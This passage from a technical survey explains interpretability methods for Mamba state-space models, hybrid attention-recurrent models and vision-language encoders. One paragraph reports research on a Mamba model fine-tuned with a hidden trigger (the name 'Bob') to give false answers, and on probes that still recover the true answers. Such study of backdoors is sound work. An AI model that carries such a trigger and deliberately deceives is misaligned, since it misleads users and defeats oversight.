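The analyst should compare the expert with others that were active on the same token and had similar weights and patches of similar length. No such match exists in a model with two active experts, so the analyst can compare pairs but should leave out pairs that did not run. A patch from an unrelated prompt tests whether the expert supplies specific information or a general boost. When Lu and colleagues patched expert 69 with its contribution from a different fact, the lead changed by −0.03 instead of +0.46.

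Finally, the analyst should select the expert on one set of prompts and test it on another, because the best of thousands of experts can stand out by chance. Lu and colleagues repeated their selection within layer 44 using five different splits of the data and five thresholds for how often an expert had to be active. All 25 combinations selected expert 69.

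## State-space layers: models without attention patterns

An attention head compares each new token with every earlier token. A state-space layer instead keeps a summary of the earlier tokens, called the recurrent state, and updates it once per token. The state has a fixed size, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. But the layer has no attention pattern for an analyst to read or hold fixed.

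The best-studied examples are the Mamba models, which stack a single kind of block instead of separate attention and MLP blocks. Each block adds its output to the same residual stream.

### The recurrence

With a state of only one number, the layer computes

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at position $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The coefficient $a_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $b_t$ how strongly the layer writes the new input, and $c_t$ how it reads the state. If the state starts at zero, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = c = 1$ throughout, three tokens give

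$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = 0.5x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_3 = 0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$$

Older state-space models use the same coefficients at every position. Mamba is selective, meaning that it computes them from the input. One positive number, the timestep $\Delta_t$, controls both forgetting and writing:

$$a_t = e^{-\Delta_t \lambda}, \qquad b_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

where $\lambda$ is a learned positive constant. If $\lambda = 1$, a timestep of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and a timestep of 3 keeps 5%. A large timestep therefore nearly erases the memory and writes the current token strongly.

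A real layer runs this recurrence in many parallel channels, 2,048 in the Mamba model with 370 million parameters. Each channel's state is a list of $N$ numbers instead of a single number.

### Hidden attention

Unrolling the recurrence for any number of tokens gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = c_i\,(a_{j+1}a_{j+2}\cdots a_i)\,b_j$$

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, call the table of these weights a hidden attention matrix. For the three-token example, it is

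| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| $y_3$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The table looks like an attention pattern and describes the recurrence exactly, but its entries have a different meaning. Without a softmax, the rows need not sum to one (the last row sums to 1.75). Entries can also be negative, because $b_j$ and $c_i$ can have either sign.

The recurrence's weight on an earlier token also depends on the tokens between it and the current one. In an attention head, the ratio between the weights on two earlier tokens depends only on those two tokens and the querying token. In the recurrence, if $a_2$ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the third output's weight on $x_1$ would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, while its weight on $x_2$ would stay at 0.5.

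A layer has one such matrix per channel, and each is a sum of $N$ simpler ones. The 370-million-parameter model has 48 layers with 2,048 channels each, which gives 98,304 matrices, compared with 144 attention patterns in the smallest GPT-2. To draw heat maps, Ali and colleagues average a layer's matrices over its channels. If two channels have weights of 1 and −1 on a token, their average is zero even though both transmit the token.

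The matrices also leave out the rest of the block. Write $r_t$ for the normalised stream vector at position $t$. The block computes

$$x_t = \mathrm{swish}\big(\mathrm{conv}(W_{\text{in}}r_{t-3},\dots,W_{\text{in}}r_t)\big), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_{\text{out}}\big(y_t \odot \mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}r_t)\big)$$

The convolution is a weighted sum over the current position and the three before it, so a large weight on $x_j$ may reflect a token up to three places earlier. The second swish term is a gate. If it is close to zero in some channel, almost nothing from that channel reaches the residual stream, whatever its hidden attention matrix contains.

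### Splitting a block's output by token

*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) includes the convolution and the gate. It splits the block's output at each position into one vector per earlier token, much as one can split an attention block's output. The swish function after the convolution makes this difficult, because applying swish to a sum doesn't give the same result as applying it to each term and then adding. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the convolution, the true result is 1.76, but applying swish to each contribution separately and adding gives 1.46. For contributions of 2 and −2, the results are 0 and 1.52 respectively.

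LaTIM nevertheless applies swish to each token's share separately, because this had a lower error than the other approximations Pitorro and Treviso tried. They also offer an exact version, which removes this swish from the model. It requires retraining, so it cannot explain a model that is already deployed.

Gradients can also be used to assign credit to tokens. A common method multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The scores should add up to the output, but *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places in a Mamba block where they don't: swish, the recurrence and the gate. The gate multiplies two factors that both depend on the input, which doubles the credit. For example, if both factors equal the input $x$, the output is $x^2$. At $x = 3$ the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so the score is $3 \times 6 = 18$.

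MambaLRP corrects this by treating half of the product as a constant when computing the gradient, which gives 9. For swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid, it holds the sigmoid constant, and for the recurrence it holds $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ constant. On a sentiment task with Mamba-130M, the uncorrected scores were far from adding up to the model's output, while the corrected ones came close. The uncorrected method raises no error, so an analyst has to check the sum of the scores against the output.

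Both methods hold the recurrence's coefficients at their recorded values, as attribution graphs do with attention patterns, so they miss a token's effect in erasing earlier information from the state. If a full stop has a large timestep and erases the subject of the previous sentence, the methods count only what the full stop writes.

Pitorro and Treviso compared the methods on models that they trained to copy a sequence. The right answer is known here, since each copied token should depend on its original. Average precision, which is 1 if a method always ranks the original first, was:

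| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – |
| LaTIM, ranking tokens by the length of their contribution | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ranking tokens by how much removing them shrinks the output | 0.47 | 0.71 |

MambaLRP does not cover Mamba-2, a later design that groups channels into heads with shared coefficients. The low scores for Mamba-1 may not all come from errors in the methods. If an earlier layer has already moved a token's content to the next position, a correct explanation of a later layer would point to that position, and this test would count that explanation as wrong.

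### Methods that need only the residual stream

The logit lens, steering vectors and probes work on the residual stream, which has the same form in Mamba as in GPT-2. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested all three on Mamba. They also tested the logit lens and steering vectors on RWKV, another family of recurrent models.

The steering vector was the average difference in the residual stream between answers that did and did not show some behaviour. It was added while the model answered new questions, and had the largest effect in the middle layers. In Mamba-2.8b, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size and training data. Steering hardly affected sycophancy in either model. These figures come from the best layer for each behaviour, so they overstate the effect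 an analyst would get from a layer chosen in advance.

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, as it does in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, the logit lens mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which is unrelated to the recurrence.

Mamba was fine-tuned to give false answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes trained on prompts with "Alice" could still recover the correct answers from the residual stream on prompts with "Bob". This also worked on harder questions, although probes trained without labels did worse.

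Later work has extended these methods. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that steered Mamba models consistently outperformed unsteered ones. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) set out to compare sparse autoencoder features in Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m. A public autoencoder existed for Pythia, but the researchers had to train their own for Mamba. The Pythia autoencoder has 32,768 features and the Mamba one has 12,288, so differences between the features may not come from the architecture.

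### Locating facts without attention or MLP blocks

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing experiments using Mamba-2.8b, a first-generation Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. They ran the model on a fact about one subject, such as Michael Jordan, then copied single activations from that run into a run about another subject, such as Pelé.

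In Mamba, restoring the residual stream had the largest effect at the subject's last token in early and middle layers, and at the prompt's last token in late layers. Meng and colleagues had found the same two sites in GPT models, where MLPs mattered at the early site and attention at the late one. The output of Mamba's recurrence had strong effects only at the late site, like attention in GPT models, but no Mamba component specialised in the early site as MLPs do. The output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ mattered at both sites.

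The fact-editing method ROME normally changes an MLP's weights. Sharma and colleagues applied it to each of Mamba's three large matrices, and edits to all three succeeded in a range of early and middle layers. Editing $W_{\text{out}}$ worked best overall. An analyst can therefore edit facts in Mamba without having found a component dedicated to storing them.

Attention knockout was harder to adapt. In a transformer, an analyst can block the route from token $k$ to token $q$ in a head by setting their attention score to minus infinity. The Mamba equivalent would be to subtract $\alpha_{qk}x_k$ from the recurrence's output at $q$. But the convolution has already mixed token $k$ into the next three inputs, $x_{k+1}$ to $x_{k+3}$, which also reach $q$. When Sharma and colleagues tried the subtraction, the model could often still use the blocked token. This failure raises no error, so an analyst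 might take the small effect as proof that token $k$ doesn't matter.

They instead replaced the vector entering the convolution at token $k$ with an average, ten layers at a time. This stops the leak but cuts the token off from all later positions, not just $q$. Blocking the subject lowered the right answer's probability most in the early layers and in layers 43 to 48. This result is consistent with the subject's information moving to the end of the prompt in late layers, but it cannot show whether the last token received that information directly or through tokens in between.

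### Patching the recurrent state

In a transformer, a layer passes information from position $t$ to later positions only through keys and values, which it computes from the residual stream at $t$. In a state-space layer, the state at $t$ can hold information that the residual stream at $t$ lacks. Suppose the state holds the numbers 3 and 5, and the layer's output at $t$ depends only on the 3. The 5 remains in the state and may affect the output at a later position, but a hook on the residual stream at $t$ would not capture it.

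To test such information, an analyst has to patch the state itself, which replaces a summary of the whole text so far. In the example with $a = 0.5$, inputs of 1, 2 and 3 give a state of 2.5 after two tokens and a final output of 4.25. Another prompt that starts with 5 and 4 has a state of 6.5 after two tokens. Patching this state into the first run raises the output by 2, and each of the first two tokens contributes 1. To measure the first token alone, the analyst would replace only its write, $b_1x_1$, which raises the output by 1.

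In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used hooks inside the recurrence to find out how the 370-million-parameter model completes short stories in which three named people go somewhere and two of them then give something to the third. The model has to supply the third name. They first blocked every layer from passing on the names that differed between two prompts, then unblocked layers one by one until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of unblocked layers included layers 15 and 39.

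In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name one position forward before the recurrence stores it, so an analyst who patched the recurrence's input at the name itself would miss the name's information. At the following position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted the average vector for one name and added the average for another, which changed the answer as intended in more than 95% of cases. Patching the state position by position had an effect from the token after the name to the end of the prompt, so the state carried the name across all the words in between.

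*Towards Universality* (2024) investigated how Mamba does the job of an induction head when a pair of tokens, A and B, recurs. An attention head can search for the earlier pair after the second A appears, whereas Mamba must already have the pair in memory. The study therefore patched the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Patching layer 17 had by far the largest effect, and patching layer 20 had a smaller one.

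Attribution patching can misestimate effects in these models because the gate multiplies two quantities that may both change. If a patch lowers both from 2 to 1, their product falls by 3, but the gradient at the original values predicts a fall of 4. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso remove this error by averaging gradients at several points between the two runs. The gate changes smoothly, unlike the routing in a mixture-of-experts model, which jumps between experts.

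States can also be hard to compare. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that when Mamba-130M processed ten sentences on unrelated topics, the first eight numbers of the raw states differed only in the fourth decimal place. Such states could look almost identical by cosine similarity even if the small differences carry the content. Subtracting the average state first would make those differences easier to see.

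### Steering and editing the state

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state with the average difference between states, the same method they used for the stream. Steering both together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two separate effects. They suggest this is because steering the stream already changes the state.

A vector added to the state can persist without further intervention. Paulo and colleagues added one once, just before RWKV's answer, and the model wrote a whole story in French. How long the change lasts depends on the decay factor $a$. After 50 tokens, a component with $a = 0.99$ keeps 61% of the change, while one with $a = 0.5$ keeps practically none.

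*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the state. The main experiments used Gated DeltaNet layers, whose state is a matrix. Each token's write to the state adds a rank-one matrix, the outer product of a key and a value. An ordinary autoencoder's features are vectors and cannot replace a write, so Young made each feature a rank-one matrix too.

To test the features, Young removed one write at a time from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that also has attention layers, and inserted the most active feature in its place. Replacing the write kept the model's prediction closer to the original than deleting it did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The gap was moderate, with deletion moving the prediction about 1.55 times as far as replacement did at the median position. On Mamba-2-370M, replacement did better than deletion at 88.1% of positions.

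Young also derived a formula for how an added write changes a token's logit. It multiplies the share of the write that survives until the later position, how well the write matches what that position reads, and how strongly the write's direction raises the token's logit. For the eight features tested, the predictions had a median $R^2$ of 0.98. Young then used the formula to choose what to write, and tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation, up from a third.

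The method has not yet been shown to work across models. Replacement did no better than chance in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both the formula and the steering failed on Mamba-2. Fewer than 1% of features reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, so a feature's label usually applies to only one training run.

### One state sink, several sets of heads

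In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested whether the components with the strongest signal for a behavior are the ones that cause it. They studied the state sink, a tendency of Mamba models to use large timesteps at boundary tokens such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker. In Mamba-2, all channels in a head share one timestep, so they looked for sinks head by head.

One set of heads, the specialists, contained those whose timestep signal rose above a threshold at the start marker but not at line breaks, punctuation or ordinary spaced words. A second set contained the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. This may be partly because the specialist criterion excludes heads that respond strongly to several kinds of token.

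They then set the heads' outputs to zero and measured how much more the model's loss rose than after removing random sets of the same size. The loss is in nats, and a rise of 0.69 halves the probability of the right token. "Start" refers to the first eight tokens after the start marker, and "line breaks" to predicting a line break:

| Heads removed | 1.3B, start | 1.3B, line breaks | 2.7B, start | 2.7B, line breaks |
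|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Highest activation | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Highest activation without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Either selection alone would have seemed to identify the circuit. In every column, however, at least one set still had an effect after Jiang and Zhang excluded the shared heads, so the overlap does not fully explain the results. In the smaller model, the specialists other than the 11 shared heads mattered less than random heads, which suggests that most of them did not perform the function their label implies.

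The specialist heads were identified by their large timesteps at boundary tokens, but that is apparently not why they matter. Removing the token-dependent part of their timesteps changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while removing their outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads also affect more than boundaries. Without them, the 2.7-billion-parameter model failed all 30 trials of finding a piece of information in a 1,024-token text. The intact model passed all 30, as did the model with a random set of heads removed instead.

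If ablating a set of heads damages a behaviour, those heads contribute to it, but other components may contribute too. Anyone who claims to have found the whole circuit should therefore select components by a second rule, then separately ablate the components unique to each set. If both ablations damage the behaviour, neither set was the whole circuit.

Jiang and Zhang think the problem arises because the shared timestep forces each head to serve several kinds of token. In first-generation Mamba, where each channel has its own timestep, they find that the selected channels do carry the effect. But they report the comparison of two overlapping sets only for Mamba-2, and removing other first-generation channels with equally strong timestep signals also reduced the retrieval score to zero, so more than one set seems to matter there too. They call for re-examining earlier findings on models with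 shared timesteps and cite Sharma and colleagues as an example. However, Sharma and colleagues studied Mamba-2.8b, which has no shared timesteps, so their results need the same check only if the problem extends beyond Mamba-2.

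## Hybrid models: layers of different kinds in one stack

Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, such as the state-space layers of the previous section. The recurrent layers save memory, and attention gives the model direct access to earlier tokens. An analyst can study the attention layers with the usual tools, but this misses information that passes between tokens through the recurrent layers.

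### Three ways to combine the layers

Many hybrids place an attention layer at regular intervals among recurrent ones. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, describe Jamba-Mini-1.6 as a stack of 32 layers that repeats a pattern of three state-space layers, one attention layer, and four more state-space layers, so it has only four attention layers. Qwen3.5, like the earlier Qwen3-Next, uses attention in every fourth layer and a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet in the rest. Some of these models also route tokens to experts in their MLPs.

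Falcon-H1 instead runs attention and state-space heads side by side in each layer, as Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. The older model Hymba does the same. As in a parallel attention and MLP block, neither kind of head can use the other's output from the same layer.

Zamba2-7B has one attention layer for every six Mamba-2 layers, but only two distinct sets of attention weights. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reports that the model reuses these two sets throughout the stack.

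### The gated delta rule

Mamba-2 adds each new write to a fading state. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh introduced, first checks what the state already holds under the new token's key, then corrects it:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - a_t S_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

The state $S_t$ is a matrix, and $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the token's key, value and query, with the key scaled to length one. The number $a_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. The product $a_t S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value that the old state, scaled by $a_t$, returns for this key, and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the layer moves that value towards $v_t$.

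Suppose the state returns 3 for some key, a new token has the value 5 under the same key, and $a_t = 1$. Simple addition would make the state return 8. The delta rule makes it return 5 if $\beta_t = 1$, and 4 if $\beta_t = 0.5$.

One can still unroll this recurrence into hidden attention weights, but a later token with the same key can now reduce an earlier token's weight to zero even with no decay ($a_t = 1$). A token with an unrelated key does not change that weight.

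### Output gates on attention

The attention layers in Qwen3.5 also differ from GPT-2's. After a head has combined its values, the model multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a gate that it computes from the querying position's own vector:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(g_i)\,W_V\,x_j, \qquad g_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_G x_i)$$

The gate turns the fixed OV map $W_O W_V$ into $W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$, which varies with the querying position $i$. A head can therefore look important in an attention heat map while writing almost nothing. For example, if a head puts all its attention on one token but every entry of the gate is 0.02, only 2% of the value gets through.

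Direct logit attribution by head still works if the code takes each head's output after the gate. Code that rebuilds the output from the attention pattern and the values alone omits the gate, so it returns an incorrect vector of the right shape. An analyst can detect this error by checking whether the heads' outputs add up to the attention block's output. If a researcher patches a head's output before the gate, the receiving prompt's gate still applies, and a nearly closed gate hides the patch's effect.

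### Where code written for GPT-2 goes wrong

In Qwen3.5-9B, the attention layers are numbers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. A loop that requests an attention pattern from layer 0 should stop with an error. If the analyst fixes this by skipping the layers without patterns, the loop returns a list of eight patterns. Counting from 0, entry 4 comes from layer 19, while layer 4 is recurrent. A plot that labels the patterns by their position in the list will assign each one to the wrong layer.

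Every layer of Falcon-H1 has attention patterns, so the same loop runs on it without an error, even though it omits the half of each layer that runs alongside attention.

Rankings of attention heads have the same gap. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) converted Llama-3.2-1B into a hybrid by keeping the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval and replacing the other 492 with state-space heads. When the researchers ablated heads one at a time, accuracy fell below 0.7 for 11 of the attention heads and 5 of the state-space heads. A ranking of attention heads alone would miss those 5 state-space heads. The critical heads are concentrated in attention partly because the researchers chose the 20 attention heads for their role in retrieval.

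Zamba2-7B reuses blocks at several depths, which complicates ablation. Editing a head's weights to remove it affects every depth where the model runs that block, while ablating the head through a hook removes it at only one depth. Both experiments are valid, but their effects can differ. Bick and colleagues found that a shared head's occurrences at different depths behaved similarly when ablated. A shared head can also pass information to itself, since a later use of the block can read what an earlier use wrote.

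### Gather and aggregate

Recurrent models are poor at looking up exact items from earlier in a text. Bick and colleagues trace this weakness to a few heads that work in two stages. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head collects the content of each option at that option's last token. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer compares these summaries and copies the letter of the right option.

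The clearest case was Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary transformer. It still scored 66% on the exam benchmark MMLU with its last 14 layers removed, along with all but one attention head in each of the last two remaining layers. Removing either of those two heads reduced the score to about 25%, the level of guessing.

Mamba models use the same two stages, but they need more heads for the second because their hidden attention is smoother and spreads to neighbouring tokens. The cut-down Llama needed one aggregate head to reach 98% of its score, while a cut-down Mamba-2 model needed two to reach 95% and a Mamba-1 model needed four to reach 86%.

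To test whether this stage explains the gap, Bick and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 layer to imitate each attention layer of Llama separately, then assembled the imitations into a model. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and restoring only one head from that layer raised it to 44%. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

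Disabling nine attention heads at the last token in Zamba2-7B, with every recurrent layer left intact, lowered MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on tests of general knowledge stayed near 70%. These nine heads were chosen for their importance to MMLU. When heads were ranked by a separate dictionary look-up task instead, removing the top ten lowered MMLU by only two points, and removing 60 lowered it to 36.2%. The apparent concentration of retrieval therefore depends heavily on how the heads are selected. The experiment also did not ablate Zamba's recurrent heads, so it cannot show that they are dispensable.

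### What survives without attention

Michalak and Abreu tested whether two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6 could find a fact hidden in a long text. When they set all attention outputs to zero while the models generated their answers, accuracy was 0% in all three. Repeating the text and the question, which can help purely recurrent models, did not help. Yet keeping about 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. In Jamba, keeping only those heads lowered the MMLU score by about six points, while removing all attention lowered it by about 42. On GLUE, a set of language tests that need less retrieval, removing all attention lowered the score by only 6.6 points.

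They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but the results show only that it requires attention. If retrieval has two necessary steps, one in each kind of layer, removing either will reduce accuracy to zero.

Afendulev and colleagues tested the two kinds of memory separately instead of deleting layers. They ran Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B on a context, then gave them a question with only the cached keys and values or only the recurrent states from that context. The models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at finding items in dictionaries and lists with the cache alone, but found none with the states alone.

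Instructions about the language of the answer gave the opposite result. The states alone preserved 70% to 80% of normal accuracy, and the cache alone preserved about 1%. After the instruction "Answer only in French", a model with only the cache could name French as the requested language, but it answered other questions in English.

Discarding one memory puts a model in an unusual condition that could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the cache from one context with the states from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first context in the language requested by the second.

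*Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied similar restrictions to question answering over long texts. Accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the task, was:

| How information from the text reaches the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and recurrent states | 30.2% | 34.6% |
| Attention only | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Recurrent states only | 5.1% | 5.0% |

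Attention alone preserved 63% of the original accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the text, but only 46% when it did not. Fine-tuning improved the use of attention and left the recurrent route unchanged. When Lee and colleagues added a training objective that blocked attention to the text, accuracy with both routes available rose by a further 3.9 points on average across six datasets. The imbalance therefore comes partly from training, not only from the limits of recurrent layers.

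In both studies, all layers ran normally while the model processed the context, so the cached keys and values already depend on the recurrent layers' output. The restrictions show which memory carries information from the context to the question, but not which layers computed that information.

### Recurrent layers can decide what attention retrieves

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, looked for that preparation. They gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one entry. The main look-up in Qwen3.5-9B happens in attention layer 19, so they intervened on each group of three recurrent layers between attention layers.

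They removed a group by setting its recurrent outputs to zero at every position and leaving its MLPs in place. In a separate test, they copied a group's outputs at the last token from a prompt that asked about another entry, and counted how often the model then answered that other question:

| Recurrent layers | Accuracy after removal | Layer 19's attention to the right entry after removal | Answers changed by copying |
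|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 16–18 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 99% |

In the intact model, layer 19 places 0.83 of its attention on the right entry. Layers 0 to 2 are necessary, but a linear map applied to each token separately can replace them on this task. Layers 16 to 18 determine which entry the model looks up. They would have seemed unimportant in an ablation scored only by accuracy, because attention layers 23 and 27 recover the answer when layer 19 fails.

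Patching one layer at a time would also have missed them. Copying the output of any single layer in the group never changed the answer. Copying the vector that enters the group at the last token never changed it either, because the information about which entry to find was in the recurrent state. When Zeng and colleagues copied the states of all three layers just before the last token, 99% of answers changed.

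They then recalculated layer 19's attention using either queries or keys from a run without layers 16 to 18. The right entry received the most attention on every prompt with the altered keys, but on only about half of the prompts with the altered queries. The recurrent layers thus supply the query that attention uses to look up the entry.

This division does not depend on the type of recurrence. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers of Granite4.0-1B, which uses Mamba-2, with Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and fitted linear maps to connect them. Accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.01 when they removed the layers and at most 0.28 when they inserted substitutes without the recurrent computation. In larger models, the work is spread across more groups of layers. Copying any single group did not redirect Qwen3.5-27B's answers, but copying five groups together changed 98%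 of them. All these results concern short artificial dictionaries, and models may process ordinary text by other routes.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tests whether recurrent layers can also perform the look-up, using questions that require two steps. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to find "Alice" before it can find the ball. On one version of the task, attention layers accounted for 95% of the step from the name to the answer in Nemotron-H, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention.

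The recurrent layers after the last attention layer offer another route. Kale and colleagues replaced these layers' states with states from a story in which Alice was in the kitchen and Bob in the garden, and left everything else unchanged. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7. The odds shifted in the same direction by smaller factors in three other hybrids. Three more showed no such effect, including the parent of a smaller model that did, so architecture family and pretraining data don't determine which models use this route.

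The swap usually did not change the model's top answer, because attention had already given "garden" a large lead. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's update at the final token, the share of stories in which the new location was the top answer rose by 22 percentage points. This helps explain how Afendulev and colleagues could find no retrieval from recurrent states. They counted correct answers, which can miss a change in odds, and they tested different models.

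The finding also limits the claim that only attention layers retrieve information. Two of the three models that Michalak and Abreu tested were RecurrentGemma models, whose recurrent state is a simple list of numbers without stored keys, so a query has nothing to match. The failure of these two models is weak evidence about hybrids whose states pair keys with values.

### What to hold fixed in an attribution graph

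Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, an analyst can similarly fix the keys, queries, gates, $a_t$ and $\beta_t$, which makes the output linear in the values. Mamba-2 layers also normalise the result after the gate, and Pitorro and Treviso hold the normalisation scale at its recorded value when they split the output by token.

Such a graph could show what a recurrent layer carries from one token to another, but it would leave out the main contribution that Zeng and colleagues found. Layers 16 to 18 of Qwen3.5-9B act through the query of layer 19. The graph treats the resulting attention pattern as given, so it would attribute almost none of the selection of the entry to these layers, even though copying their output changes nearly every answer. Fixing the attention patterns in a hybrid can therefore hide what whole groups of recurrent layers do.

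The sparse dictionaries trained on hybrids so far do not yet describe how a recurrent state becomes an attention query. Young's autoencoders describe writes to the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders imitate an expert layer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. For now, an analyst can copy the outputs of each group of recurrent layers between matched prompts and record which attention patterns change.

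## Multimodal encoders: inputs that are not words

A vision-language model takes images as well as text. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each image into a set of vectors. Models differ in how they pass these vectors to the language model, and this determines which interpretability methods fail.

### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an open model, has the simplest design. It resizes an image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches. Its vision encoder, CLIP, turns each patch into a vector. The patches attend to one another inside the encoder, so each vector also reflects other parts of the image. A small MLP, the projection, then maps each vector to the width of the language model's residual stream. The model places the 576 resulting vectors, called visual tokens, before the question in its input sequence.

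The encoder produces a vector $e_j$ for each patch $j$. At a visual position, the stream starts from $x_j^0 = P(e_j)$, where $P$ is the projection, instead of a row of the embedding matrix. The language model then processes visual tokens and words in the same way. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) writes the stream in these models as the usual sum of a starting vector and sublayer outputs.

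Visual tokens break the assumption that every input is a vocabulary item. In some models, each visual token combines multiple image patches. Gemma 3, for example, pools 4,096 patches into 256 visual tokens.

Direct attribution works only as far back as the projection's output. A head at the last position $i$ writes $A_{ij}W_O W_V x_j$ for each visual token $j$, and $x_j$ splits into $P(e_j)$ and the writes of earlier sublayers. But $P$ and the encoder are not linear, and a tool with hooks only in the language model records nothing inside them. If part of a logit is attributed to visual token 300, it can't be assigned to the pixels of patch 300, because the encoder has already mixed information from different patches. Tracing further back requires hooks in the encoder. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* lists components for two types of vision encoder and for the projection.

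### Image features outside the sequence

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision has no visual tokens. Eight of the 40 layers in its 11-billion-parameter version are cross-attention layers, in which text positions read the image features directly. The queries come from the residual stream, and the keys and values come from the image features $e_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K e_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,e_j$$

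A tool that records only attention between tokens misses image information that enters through cross-attention layers. If a script blocks attention to the image's place in the prompt, the image can still reach the text through those layers. The analyst may then see a small effect and wrongly conclude that the model ignores the image. Direct logit attribution can reveal the omission, because the contributions don't add up to the logit if the tool leaves out the cross-attention outputs.

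Circuit searches also need a different list of connections, because earlier heads can affect the queries of a cross-attention head but not its keys or values. Replacing the image features changes all eight layers at once, so to test one layer, an analyst has to replace the keys and values in that layer alone.

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) patched attention and MLP sublayers in five models, using separate code for each way of connecting the image. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the attention sublayer in layer 3, one of the eight cross-attention layers, supported correct answers more clearly than any other component.

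### Features added at several layers

Qwen3-VL puts visual tokens in the sequence, as LLaVA does, but also adds image features to the stream later. According to the technical report by Qwen (2025), the model takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, gives each level its own projection, and adds the results to the visual positions in the first three layers of the language model. The final vector at a visual position is then

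$$x_j^{L} = x_j^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_j^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}_j^{l}\big) + \sum_{l=1}^{3} v_j^{l}$$

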